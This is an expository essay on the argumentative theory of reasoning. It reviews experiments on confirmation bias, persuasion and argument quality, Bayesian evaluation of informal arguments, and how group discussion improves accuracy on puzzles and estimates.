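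The explanation is that winning and losing give people different reasons to bet again. A winner can say that she is only risking half of what she has just won, and a loser can say that he has a chance to make up for his loss. Someone who doesn't know the result can't give either reason. Tversky and Shafir tested this with a version in which the reason to bet again was the same after a win and after a loss. Participants then made the same choices whether or not they knew the result.

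Mercier and Sperber suggest several ways to test whether reasoning causes such mistakes. If it does, the mistakes should increase when people have to justify themselves and decrease when a second task occupies their minds, and other animals shouldn't make them. The sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue with a failing project because they have already spent so much on it, fits part of this pattern. Adults commit it readily, while children and animals seem much less prone to it. This counts against the view that reasoning corrects our mistakes, although children and animals may just take less notice of what they have already spent.

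The order in which people consider their options can also affect their answers. According to query theory, which Mercier discusses, people search their memory for support for one intuition at a time, and the first search interferes with the later ones. In some experiments, researchers reversed people's answers by changing which intuition they considered first.

### Would a good persuader be lazy?

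Several critics think laziness serves a persuader poorly. Peters cites an objection from Sterelny that speakers who foresee a criticism have more time to prepare a convincing reply. Many criticisms are easy to foresee because they come from obvious interests and common knowledge. According to Peters, *The enduring enigma of reason* adds that people who offer poor arguments risk looking foolish, which harms them if they depend on their reputation to find partners.

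Mercier and Sperber argue that objections often depend on what a particular listener wants or knows, so responding to them takes much less effort than predicting them. In their replies to critics, they add that if an easy argument persuades the audience, finding a better one would waste effort, and that if it fails, the audience will usually explain what is wrong with it. They agree that foreseeing objections is valuable and that medieval scholars trained for it in formal disputations, but they regard it as a skill that takes a lot of practice.

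This answer is convincing for a conversation like Sarah and Martin's, in which a failed first attempt does little harm. It is less convincing for a speech to a crowd or a plea to a hostile stranger, where the speaker may get only one chance. The criticism also applies more to laziness than to bias, since a lawyer who prepares for the other side's best points is still looking for a way to win.

Laziness in speakers also helps listeners. If most people offer the first reason that comes to mind, listeners mostly hear untested arguments, and one good objection may be enough to expose a bad one. A bad argument would be much harder to expose if the speaker had prepared for every likely objection.

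### Rival explanations of the bias

Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, questions whether speakers gain from the bias. The bias helps them persuade others of what they already believe, which is not always in their interest. If I convince you that I know where to find nutritious food, you might help produce more of it, or you might eat what I would have eaten. A different ability, to make people believe whatever suited the speaker, would clearly be useful.

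The objection is weaker for joint decisions such as Martin's, where the speaker wants the other person to act on the belief. People can also keep quiet about beliefs that would hurt them if shared, so they probably benefit more from spreading the beliefs they argue for than from spreading an average belief. Even so, Mercier and Sperber need to show that speakers usually gain, which examples alone can't do.

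A more traditional explanation is that people have too little working memory to consider alternatives to their first answer. Mercier and Sperber reply that people can consider alternatives when they dislike a conclusion. Given premises that seem to imply "All fish are trout", they try to show that the opposite follows, and they make fewer mistakes than with believable conclusions. They don't spend any longer on these problems, so they seem to be reasoning in a different direction rather than reasoning more.

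Michel and Peters (2020), in *Confirmation bias without rhyme or reason*, argue that confirmation bias also exists outside reasoning. This would undermine the theory's main evidence, because a bias that evolved for arguing should occur only in reasoning. Mercier and Sperber accept that their account would be weaker if the bias were widespread in the mind, but deny that it is.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as bias. Someone who remembers leaving her keys in her trousers will look there first and won't think about her jacket. Mercier and Sperber call this ordinary trust in a belief, and it is also an efficient way to find out whether the belief is wrong. This defence covers where people look for evidence, but it would not cover cases in which they gave too little weight to contrary evidence they had already found.

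Peters proposes another function for the bias. People sometimes change the world to fit their beliefs, especially beliefs about one another. For example, a teacher who wrongly thinks a student is above average may give him harder work and more encouragement, and his performance may improve until she is right. Several studies found that such beliefs came true only when the person who held them was certain. Peters suggests that the bias evolved partly because it keeps people certain long enough for their beliefs to come true.

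One difficulty for Peters's account is that people are also biased about physics and climate change, where believing something can't make it true. He replies that a trait can evolve for one purpose and affect other things too, and he claims only that this is one function of the bias. His account explains why people hold on to their beliefs, but it explains less well why they judge an argument more accurately when they think a stranger wrote it.

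The bias might also have evolved because it helped groups. If each member is committed to a different proposal, the group will explore all of them more thoroughly. *Can confirmation bias improve group learning*, a modelling study, supports part of this idea. In its model, moderate bias kept individuals working on theories that looked unpromising, and some of these turned out to be worthwhile. Stronger bias made individuals ignore the theories they did not favour, and the group could become polarized.

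The model shows that a group can benefit from the bias, but it doesn't show that the bias evolved for this reason. Peters notes that a trait that harms individuals won't easily spread just because it helps their group, and that small ancestral groups may have had too little diversity of opinion. The second point also counts against Mercier and Sperber's division of labour, though people who share a culture can still disagree about where to camp.

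*The Evolution of Reason Giving and Confirmation Bias* argues that three attempts to explain confirmation bias as a design feature of reasoning between people all fail. The evidence that people argue in a biased and lazy way is currently much stronger than the evidence for any account of why they evolved to do so.

### Confidence when nobody objects

A person who reasons alone meets no opposition as she collects reasons for one side, so she may become more confident without becoming more accurate. In a 1980 study that Mercier and Sperber cite, Koriat and his colleagues asked general knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. After answering, some participants had to give reasons for their answer and others reasons against it. The second group was much less overconfident. Those who gave supporting reasons were as overconfident as people who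 gave none, which suggests that people think of supporting reasons anyway.

Research on attitudes suggests that supporting reasons do affect confidence, although the previous result alone could also mean that they have no effect. In one experiment, participants listened to a recording of someone who sounded either very pleasant or very unpleasant. Those who then thought about the person formed more extreme opinions than those who did something else. In other research, participants wrote a short essay about the subject they were judging, and the change in their attitudes matched the direction and number of the arguments they wrote.

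Knowledge offers little protection against bias, because people need to know something about a subject to find arguments for their side. Mercier notes that the best reasoners and the best informed people are sometimes the most biased. But solitary reasoning does not always entrench a belief, and people occasionally change their minds when they fail to find a good enough justification. They also tend to reason in a more balanced way about a subject after discussing it with others, because they can remember some of the counterarguments.

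## How people judge the arguments of others

Listeners gain from arguments only if they accept good ones much more often than bad ones, and Mercier predicts that they will be "demanding but objective". Psychologists had been collecting evidence on this since the 1970s to find out what makes a message persuasive.

In a 1979 experiment, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave college students a message in favour of a new exam that undergraduates would have to pass to graduate. Some learned that the proposal was for their own university, and others that it was for a distant university they knew little about.

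Petty and Cacioppo also gave some students strong arguments and others weak ones. One of the strong arguments in their collection was that grades at Duke University had risen by 31 percent since it introduced such an exam, compared with 8 percent at similar universities without one. The weak arguments included claims that the exam would make students more anxious and that it would bring more support from parents.

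In *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, Johnson and Eagly (1989) describe how having something at stake made students' opinions depend more on the quality of the arguments. When an exam would affect the students themselves, strong arguments persuaded them more and weak arguments persuaded them less. They also had more favourable thoughts about the strong arguments and more unfavourable thoughts about the weak ones.

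### Two routes to persuasion

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, explain results like this by distinguishing two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think carefully about the arguments, and their attitude depends on whether their thoughts are mostly favourable. On the peripheral route, they rely on a simple cue, such as the speaker's expertise or good looks. People take the central route only if they are motivated and able to think about the message. In Petty and Cacioppo's example of a proposal to reform taxes, one person might go to the library and rework her own taxes under the new system, while another supports the plan because he trusts the Treasury Secretary. Most people fall between these extremes.

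Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the effects of argument quality and speaker status together. They told 145 undergraduates that an exam would begin either next year or in ten years, and that a speech in favour of it came from either a Princeton professor or a high school student. Students who expected to take the exam responded to the quality of the arguments and ignored the speaker's status, while the others responded to status and ignored quality.

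Chaiken (1980) found a similar pattern when she told some participants that they would later discuss the topic of the message. These participants changed their opinions more when the message contained more arguments, and liking the speaker made no difference. Participants who expected to discuss something else were swayed instead by how likable the speaker was. This fits the argumentative theory, since expecting to discuss the topic was enough to make people pay attention to the reasons.

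People can also use the number of arguments as a cue. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* describes a 1984 experiment in which Petty and Cacioppo varied the number and quality of arguments. A longer list was more persuasive to uninvolved participants, almost regardless of the arguments' quality, while adding weak arguments did not make involved participants any more persuaded.

If careful listeners resist weak arguments by thinking of objections as they listen, known as counterarguing, then distracting them should make weak arguments more persuasive. In 1976, Petty, Wells and Brock found that moderate distraction did make people more likely to agree with a weak message, because it interrupted their objections, but it made a strong message less persuasive.

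Later reviews support the main result. Johnson and Eagly found that strong arguments persuaded people with a personal stake in the outcome more than people without one. They also found, less consistently, that weak arguments persuaded people with a stake less. In 2015 Carpenter combined 134 effects from experiments that varied both the quality of the arguments and how carefully people thought about them. Strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones when people thought carefully, though this difference was smaller in studies that measured attitudes both before and after the message.

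People examine arguments mainly when they have a reason to make the effort. A student has a good reason to examine arguments about an exam she may have to pass to get her degree. Someone who reads about a policy in another country has much less reason, and a persuader can often influence him with arguments he hasn't seriously checked.

### The circularity problem

All this evidence depends on what the researchers meant by a strong argument. Petty and Cacioppo chose their arguments by testing them on people beforehand. They counted a message as strong if people asked to think about it had mostly favourable thoughts, and as weak if they had mostly unfavourable ones.

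The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe pointed out in 1990 that this makes part of the result true by definition. If careful readers had failed to prefer the "strong" arguments, the researchers would have concluded that the arguments weren't strong. He compared the finding to a report that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried". The pretests measured persuasive strength, so an experiment that uses them can't show on its own that people respond to evidential strength.

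O'Keefe's objection does not affect the finding about when people bother to think about arguments. The definition covers only how people react once they do, so it was a real discovery that students think harder about an exam at their own university than about one somewhere else. It is still an open question whether thinking harder brings them closer to the truth.

Asking more people how strong the arguments are doesn't solve the problem. Johnson and Eagly had 182 undergraduates rate the arguments from the studies they reviewed. They defined a strong argument as one that would be hard to refute, and told the students to set aside their own opinions. But the ratings still measured how strong the arguments seemed to the students.

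*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) used a standard that did not depend on the audience. Two judges, one a lecturer in argumentation, assessed the eighteen exam arguments using a list of critical questions for each type of argument. They asked of the Duke argument, for example, whether anything else could explain the rise in grades. For the nine strong arguments, 90 percent of the answers were favourable and 3 percent unfavourable. For the nine weak ones, 71 percent were still favourable and 25 percent unfavourable. The arguments that students found convincing were therefore also better by this standard.

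But students may have preferred the better arguments simply because the promised consequences were more desirable. Nobody needs to examine the evidence to see that a higher starting salary is more attractive than more anxiety. In *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, Areni and Lutz (1988) distinguish how likely a promised consequence is from how desirable it is. When they had participants rate the exam arguments on both, the strong and weak sets differed only in desirability.

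In one experiment in the 2002 study, both versions of a message promised the same benefits and differed only in the evidence for them. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read that an oral exam would raise grades, improve teaching and lead to higher starting salaries. In the weak version, the university where grades had risen had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. The evidence for better teaching came from one of the teachers rather than the Ministry of Education, and the evidence on salaries came from a single hotel and catering school, not a university.

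These flaws made no detectable difference to the students' attitudes, even when the exam was due at their own university the next year. Only 2 of the 302 thoughts the students wrote down about the message mentioned any of the flaws.

With only fifteen students in each condition, the experiment could not rule out a modest effect, and some students may have noticed a flaw without writing it down. But if they had noticed flaws as readily as they notice unattractive consequences, more than two of their comments should have mentioned a flaw. The sensitivity to "argument quality" in the earlier experiments probably reflects, at least in part, how much people like what an argument promises.

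### A Bayesian standard

Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford (2007), in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation*, propose a more general standard. They treat an argument's premises as evidence and ask how much that evidence should change the probability of the conclusion. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief, gives the answer. In its odds form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

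The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If *C* is the claim and *E* is the evidence, the full equation is

P(*C* | *E*) / P(not *C* | *E*) = [P(*C*) / P(not *C*)] × [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)],

where P(*C* | *E*) means the probability of *C* given *E*. A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worthless, and a higher ratio means that it supports the claim more strongly.

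Suppose you are taking a train tomorrow, and a friend tells you there won't be a strike because the railway's website doesn't mention one. Logic textbooks call this an argument from ignorance and often list it as a fallacy. Before your friend spoke, you put the chance of no strike at 60 percent, which is odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

Now suppose the website announces nine out of ten strikes and never announces one that isn't going to happen. The chance that it doesn't mention a strike is 1 if there is no strike and only 0.1 if there is one. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.1 = 10, so the odds of no strike rise to 15, a probability of about 94 percent, which makes your friend's argument a good one.

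If the website announces only one strike in five, the chance that it fails to mention a strike is 0.8. The likelihood ratio falls to 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the probability rises only to about 65 percent. Your friend's argument has the same words and form as before, but now you learn very little from it. Hahn and Oaksford think that many traditional fallacies are like this, including slippery slopes and some circular arguments. Whether such an argument is good or bad depends on its content and can't be judged from its form alone.

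In 2004, Oaksford and Hahn tested how people judge arguments by showing them short dialogues about the effects of a drug. They varied how much evidence one speaker had (one experiment or fifty, for example), how strongly the other speaker already believed the claim, and whether the claim was that the drug had an effect or that it didn't. Participants judged how convinced the other speaker should be, and all three factors affected their judgments roughly as Bayes' rule requires. The researchers' Bayesian model closely matched the average ratings, partly because they could adjust its probabilities to fit them.

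In *Because Hitler Did It!* (2012), Adam Harris, Anne Hsu and Jens Madsen studied arguments that a policy must be bad because Hitler favoured it. In two of their experiments, they asked participants for the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs and calculated how convincing the argument should be for someone with those beliefs. In another, they gave participants the relevant frequencies. Participants' ratings of the argument matched the calculations well in both cases.

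Mercier cites similar results from studies that used classical logic or lists of fallacies as their standard. In one study, people appropriately discounted an appeal to authority when the authority was not an expert or had a conflict of interest.

That looks inconsistent with the Nijmegen experiment, in which a teacher vouched for the quality of his own teaching and almost nobody objected. The difference may lie in the task. Experiments on fallacies usually present a short argument and ask participants how good it is. The Nijmegen students read a longer message and then gave their opinion of the exam, so they had to notice the flaws without prompting. People may be able to judge a flaw sensibly once they notice it, but often fail to notice it.

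The Bayesian standard is also limited, because researchers who use participants' own probabilities test only whether people draw consistent conclusions from what they believe. If you mistakenly think that the railway's website announces almost every strike, you will find your friend's argument very strong without making any mistake in reasoning. Evidential strength is a higher standard, because it depends on what a well-informed person would believe about the website.

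### Unwelcome conclusions

People may find it easiest to evaluate arguments fairly when they have few firm opinions or values to defend, as with an imaginary drug or a new university exam. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* describes two experiments in which a personal stake made people respond more to the quality of arguments, though in the first this happened only among people who said they knew little about the topic. Johnson and Eagly also found that people were harder to persuade when an issue touched their lasting values.

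In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996), Kari Edwards and Edward Smith asked people to judge arguments about divisive issues such as the death penalty. Participants spent longer on arguments whose conclusions they disagreed with, thought of more objections to them and rated them as weaker than arguments for their own side.

Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) found the same bias in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, a study of arguments about gun control and affirmative action. They told participants to set their feelings aside and judge the arguments fairly, but participants still rated arguments for their own side as stronger and spent more time on the opposing ones, largely to attack them. Those with the strongest views and those who knew the most about politics tended to become more extreme.

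Some extra scrutiny of an argument is reasonable when you have good grounds for thinking its conclusion is false, because it is then more likely than usual to contain an error. A person who sees a proof that 1 equals 2, for example, should look for the mistake, because there certainly is one.

A listener can easily let her doubts about a claim count too heavily against the evidence for it. Suppose she thinks a claim has a 20 percent chance of being true, and then hears four independent pieces of evidence for it, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Her odds should rise from 0.25 to 4, a probability of 80 percent. If she dismisses each piece as worthless because she doubts the claim, she will stay at 20 percent however many she hears. Her prior odds already include her doubt, so she counts it twice if she also treats it as a flaw in the evidence.

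Alexander Coppock concludes in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that arguments also influence people who disagree with them. He brings together many survey experiments in which researchers randomly chose who would receive a piece of political information and compared their attitudes with those of a control group. People usually moved a little in the direction of the information, and those who had opposed its conclusion moved about as much as those who had supported it.

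One of the experiments behind this conclusion revisited a famous 1979 study by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They had given mixed evidence about capital punishment to 48 students, half supporters and half opponents, and asked how their views had changed. Both groups reported becoming more extreme. Andrew Guess and Coppock (2020) instead varied which evidence people read and compared the groups' attitudes. They found no such backlash, either in this experiment or in others on gun control and the minimum wage.

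Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) reached a similar result about factual corrections in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. They tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that reliably made people believe the false claim more strongly. In 2016, Mercier had suggested that such backfire effects occur because people think of objections to a message and nobody is there to answer them. That may still explain why people resist a message, but backfire now seems much less common than it did then.

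The evidence of bias and the evidence of parallel change are compatible because they mostly concern different measures. A supporter of the death penalty can call an opposing argument feeble and still become slightly less sure of his position. Bayes' rule does not require people who see the same evidence to end up agreeing. A single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 moves a doubter from 20 to 33 percent confidence and a supporter from 80 to 89 percent.

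Coppock's results are good evidence that arguments can move people with strong opinions, but weaker evidence that people can tell good arguments from bad ones. Two groups that move towards whatever information they receive would also move towards misleading information. To know whether listeners benefit, we also need to know how much less they move when an argument is bad.

### Bad inferences, false premises and missing facts

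An argument can mislead people in several ways, and skill at spotting one kind of flaw may not help with another. In *Understanding, evaluating, and producing arguments* (2011), the philosopher Maralee Harrell distinguishes judging whether the premises are true from judging whether they would support the conclusion if they were true. A careful listener should also notice when the speaker has left out something important.

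In the train example, your friend would make a bad inference if she concluded from the website that your train will arrive on time. She would rely on a false premise if the website did mention a strike. And she would leave something out if she knew that nobody had updated the website for a month and didn't tell you.

Most of the evidence concerns bad inferences, which children can spot from an early age. Mercier describes an experiment in which three-year-olds heard two characters disagree about where a dog had gone. The children tended to believe the one who had seen the dog go that way over the one who merely repeated that it had gone that way. But in another study, children up to the age of eight had trouble telling good reasons for sharing things unequally from bad ones.

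Adults can recognise a good inference even when it shows that they were wrong. In one study that Mercier cites, people who had answered a short mathematical puzzle incorrectly heard an argument for the right answer. Those who had been confident were as likely to change their minds as those who had been unsure. But adults also make many mistakes when judging arguments, as Trouche and his colleagues found when they presented people's own arguments to them as somebody else's.

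Harrell thinks that people without training are generally poor at evaluating arguments. In studies that Mercier and Sperber cite, people often mistook harmless repetition for circular reasoning, and who they thought had the burden of proof depended on who had spoken first. They also tended to reason worse when taking part in an argument than when watching one, which fits poorly with the theory that reasoning is for arguing. Harrell's own research suggests that untrained college students can find the conclusion of a simple argument, but struggle to identify its premises and explain how they support it.

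These weaknesses matter less if people judge arguments intuitively, as Mercier and Sperber believe. Someone can notice a wrong note without being able to read music. Still, the results suggest that people are fairly good at judging short, simple inferences and much less reliable with longer ones.

The classic persuasion experiments provide much less evidence about how people handle false premises. The students who read about grades at Duke had no way to check the figures. The judges who analysed the exam arguments didn't check the figures either, and saw no reason to doubt that grades had risen. In such experiments, a participant can do very well by accepting every stated fact and considering only what follows from it.

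People can miss a false premise even when they know the truth. In 1981 Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. The false premise sounded close enough to the truth, and the question drew attention to the number of animals. Arguments, like this question, direct attention away from their premises and towards what follows from them. Researchers have since used AI systems as persuaders to test more directly whether people notice false claims in conversation.

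There is least evidence on whether people notice what an argument omits, and that evidence isn't encouraging. In the Nijmegen experiment, the weak message stated that the university had switched to tutorials, yet students didn't object that the tutorials might explain the better grades. If the message had not mentioned tutorials, students would have had to think of that explanation themselves.

Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky studied omissions more directly in *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence* (1996). Their participants read about legal disputes and predicted how a jury would decide. Some read only one side's arguments, knowing that the other side had arguments too. They still leaned towards the side they had read, and they were more confident than participants who had read both sides, although their predictions were less accurate. Prompting participants to think about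 the other side reduced the bias.

Participants knew that some arguments were missing, which should have made them less confident, even though they could hardly have known what those arguments were. In a real courtroom, the opposing lawyer would have supplied them, as the other person usually does in an everyday disagreement.

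## When discussion makes groups more accurate

If people who disagree supply the arguments the other side leaves out, a group should be able to solve problems that most of its members get wrong on their own. The best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a card puzzle that about one person in ten solves working alone.

### Working through the four cards

The cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the cards to turn are the ones that could have that pair.

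| Card | What could be on the back | Could it break the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| E | An even or odd number | Yes, if the number is odd |
| K | An even or odd number | No, because the rule says nothing about consonants |
| 4 | A vowel or consonant | No, because the rule allows either with an even number |
| 7 | A vowel or consonant | Yes, if the letter is a vowel |

Someone who understands the puzzle can ask those who chose the 4 which letter on its back would break the rule. They will find that none would. She can then ask the same about the 7, and they will probably see that an A would break the rule.

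The selection task is a demonstrable problem, meaning that a person with the right answer can show others that it is right. She still needs the time, ability and motivation to explain it, and the others need to know enough to follow her.

David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave the task to 143 undergraduates. Thirty-two of them worked alone, and the rest worked in 20 groups of five or six. Half the groups went straight to discussion, while members of the other half first answered by themselves. The task was solved by 9 percent of the students working alone, 70 percent of the groups that went straight to discussion, and 80 percent of the groups whose members had answered first. Mercier and Sperber summarise this work as a rise from about 10 to 80 percent, using the higher of the two group results.

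In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to solve the task and then estimate how well individuals and groups would do. Most participants, including specialists, underestimated the benefit of discussion.

### "Truth wins" and its ceiling

Psychologists describe the usual result on demonstrable problems as "truth wins". As soon as one member understands the problem, she convinces the rest, even if no one else had the right answer.

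If that is all that happens, a group can succeed only if it contains a solver. Let *p* be the share of people who solve the problem alone and *n* the size of the group. The chance that a randomly formed group contains at least one solver is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

When *p* is 10 percent, a group of five has a 41 percent chance of containing a solver, and a group of six has a 47 percent chance. Moshman and Geil's groups succeeded 75 percent of the time overall, well above this ceiling.

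One possible reason is chance. Only three of the 32 students who worked alone solved the task, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 25 percent. If it were 22 percent, between 71 and 77 percent of groups of five or six would include someone who could solve the task alone, and "truth wins" would explain the whole result. There were also only 20 groups, so their success rate may have been high by chance.

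Comparing individuals with groups can mislead in other ways. Students in groups may have spent longer on the puzzle, and individuals might also do better with more time or a second attempt. A group also gets full credit for an answer that some of its members accepted without understanding. A better design has the same people answer alone, then together, then alone again, while control participants answer alone every time. Mercier and Sperber report that groups also do better in experiments of this kind.

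Groups can also do better than their best member by combining partial insights. One student might see that the 7 matters and another that the 4 doesn't, although neither has the full answer. Psychologists call this an assembly bonus, and Mercier and Sperber cite many experiments that found one.

A group score alone can't show which of these things happened. In one experiment with a different puzzle, 22 percent of students solved it alone, and 14 of 22 groups solved it. The groups had four members on average, so the formula predicts that 63 percent would include someone who had solved it alone, almost exactly the share that succeeded. But only 11 groups did. All 11 succeeded, and so did three groups in which nobody had solved it alone, so the overall score matched "truth wins" partly by coincidence.

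### Argument or confidence

Groups may do well because people who have the right answer are surer of it and the others give in to whoever sounds most certain. The experiment with 22 groups was part of an attempt to separate the effect of confidence from the effect of arguments. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, began by removing confidence as a factor.

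Forty-two students in Paris answered three short mathematical puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. After answering, each student read a printed argument by an earlier participant, with no indication of how sure its author had been.

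Students who had given a wrong answer and read an argument for the right one changed their minds in 18 of 40 cases. In the 35 cases where a student had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one, nobody switched.

This shows that good arguments can persuade without relying on confidence. It is weaker evidence of how well people resist bad ones, because those who faced the bad arguments already understood the problem. A listener who had no answer yet might have found "the bat costs a dollar, so the ball costs ten cents" convincing.

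The next experiment used a puzzle about three people. Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her.

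An argument for the right answer persuaded 65 of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong one, and 62 of those 65 could then explain the right answer correctly. The half who had been more confident in their wrong answer changed their minds about as often as the less confident half (42 percent against 36 percent).

Trouche and colleagues also checked whether people were responding only to the wording. They changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, so that "can't tell" became correct, and showed participants the same arguments. This time only 1 of 26 changed her mind. People evidently noticed that the argument no longer worked, though accepting it also meant giving up an answer that was both correct and intuitive.

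In the group experiment, students at the University of Neuchâtel rated their confidence before discussing the same puzzle. In 4 of the 11 groups with a solver, another member was more confident than the solver, but the solver still prevailed each time. The 11 groups exclude one that had a solver but settled on the wrong answer. Its members objected that widowers and people in civil unions might be neither married nor unmarried, which is a defensible reading of the question.

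The students then tried new versions of the puzzle alone. Of the 55 whose groups had reached the right answer, 31 solved both new versions. One version had a different answer, so they could not have solved both by repeating a confident classmate's "yes". In a similar experiment, ten-year-olds who came across the right answer in a group discussion did about as well on new problems as those who heard an adult explain it.

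Confidence mattered more on one of the children's problems, an arithmetic question about a stamp collector's purchases and sales. Groups that contained a solver succeeded in only 8 of 13 cases on this problem, compared with 14 of 15 on two others. The solvers had understood the problem and simply added and subtracted the amounts in turn. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the solvers may have found it hard to contradict a confident classmate.

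Other studies found that confidence matters too. Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek had pairs of people solve easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs in which the more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs in which the more confident partner was wrong. Nicholas Aramovich and James Larson found that when only one person had the right answer and was unsure of it, that person sometimes never mentioned it.

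Trouche and colleagues chose problems on which arguments were most likely to matter. Their results are strong evidence that people can follow an argument despite someone else's confidence, but weaker evidence that they usually do. Someone also has to voice the argument before it can persuade anyone.

### How right answers spread

In larger groups, people who have just changed their minds have to convince others. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) used the same two puzzles to test whether people can do this. They divided 226 students in Lyon into 12 groups averaging 19 members. After working alone, students in half the groups discussed the problem with their neighbours, while those in the other half could only look at their neighbours' answers.

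Right answers spread quickly in the groups that talked, even when only 2 of 14 students or 3 of 24 had them at first. Seeing other people's answers did not speed up improvement on either puzzle. In one of the talking groups, nobody had solved one of the puzzles after the individual phase, and the group stayed wrong to the end, as "truth wins" would predict.

Claidière and colleagues then passed written arguments about Paul and Linda along chains of people online. Each participant answered the puzzle, read an argument from the previous step, and wrote an argument for their final answer. After eight steps, the arguments were as persuasive as at the start. People apparently rebuilt the argument from their own understanding instead of remembering its wording. In a follow-up, 26 people changed their minds after reading incomplete arguments, such as one saying only that Linda's marital status made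 no difference. Of those 26, 18 went on to write complete arguments.

However, the experimenters passed on only complete and correct arguments by people who had started with the wrong answer. This was a fair way to test whether arguments weaken as people repeat them, but it doesn't show that a right answer would survive in a chain without that selection. In the follow-up, only about a third of the people who began with the wrong answer and read a complete argument both accepted it and could write a complete one themselves.

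A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that 10 percent of each generation solve the puzzle alone, and everyone else reads one argument from the previous generation. If *x* is the share of people who have the right argument, and *T* is the chance that somebody who reads it will accept it and pass it on, then *x* settles where

*x* = 0.1 + 0.9 × *T* × *x*.

If *T* is one third, only about 14 percent of people end up with the right argument, and even if *T* is 90 percent, only 53 percent do. Claidière and colleagues simulated this process and found that right answers spread much further when people saw several arguments. With *T* at 50 percent, the share of people who get the answer right rises from 18 percent among those who see one argument to about half among those who see three. But the model assumes that a wrong argument never persuades anyone who has the right one, which is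 reasonable for this puzzle but doubtful for most public controversies.

Claidière and colleagues also tested whether a majority or an authority could replace the argument. They told some participants that 45 out of 50 people had chosen the right answer, and none of those who had given a wrong answer changed it. When the experimenters announced the right answer, 39 percent switched, and adding an argument raised this to 78 percent. Few of those who had switched on authority alone could explain the answer, and none mentioned the authority when asked for their reasons, so its influence would probably not have spread from them to other people.

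Most of these participants lived in France, Switzerland or the United States, so the benefit of discussion might not extend to people elsewhere. Mercier reports that performance on similar problems also improved after discussion among college students in Japan and adults in a traditional Maya community. This is evidence against the idea that the benefit depends on Western schooling or a taste for open debate, although two more populations are too few to establish that it is universal.

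### Estimates and other uncertain answers

Most disagreements are about questions that nobody can settle with a short proof. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people at a live event general knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They answered alone, then agreed on answers in groups of five, then answered alone again. The average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the initial individual answers, and even the average of only four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones.

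This is surprising because averaging thousands of answers already removes most of the errors that people make independently, leaving the errors they share, such as a general tendency to guess too low. Four groups could hardly have been more accurate than that average unless discussion had reduced the shared errors too. The groups might have done this by arguing, for example from the height of a familiar building, or by ignoring the wildest guesses.

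Discussion can also make a crowd less accurate. In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (2022), Mercier and Nicolas Claidière point out that averaging works best when people's opinions are diverse and independent, and that discussion tends to reduce both. But discussion may improve each person's answer.

These effects can work against each other. Suppose a tower is 300 metres high, and three people guess 200, 260 and 380. Their average is 280, which is 20 metres too low. After talking, they guess 250, 260 and 270. Two of the guesses are now much closer to the truth and the other is unchanged, but the average is 260, which is 40 metres too low. The average got worse because there is no longer a high guess to balance the low ones.

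The general rule, with each error squared, is

error of the average = average individual error − spread of the guesses around their average.

Discussion therefore makes the crowd more accurate only if it reduces individual errors by more than it reduces the spread. It can make individuals more accurate without improving the crowd's accuracy, so a study's conclusion may depend on which it measures.

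Confidence probably has more influence on questions like these. Trouche and colleagues note that people give more weight to confident opinions when estimating numbers. On perceptual and general knowledge questions, researchers can reproduce the outcome of a discussion fairly well by weighting members' opinions by confidence alone. Weighting by confidence makes sense if more confident people are more often right, but it doesn't depend on anyone's arguments.

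Mercier also lists studies in which discussion improved lie detection, medical diagnosis, judicial decisions, and economic and political forecasts. The improvements were roughly 30 percent or less, whereas groups did two or three times as well as individuals on some of the logic and mathematics problems. The difference is partly arithmetical, since people who are already right more than half the time can't become three times as accurate.

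### When discussion fails

When people who already agree discuss a subject, they often end up with a more extreme version of their shared view. Psychologists call this group polarization. The argumentative theory predicts it, because each member offers reasons for the shared view and nobody has a motive to look for flaws in those reasons.

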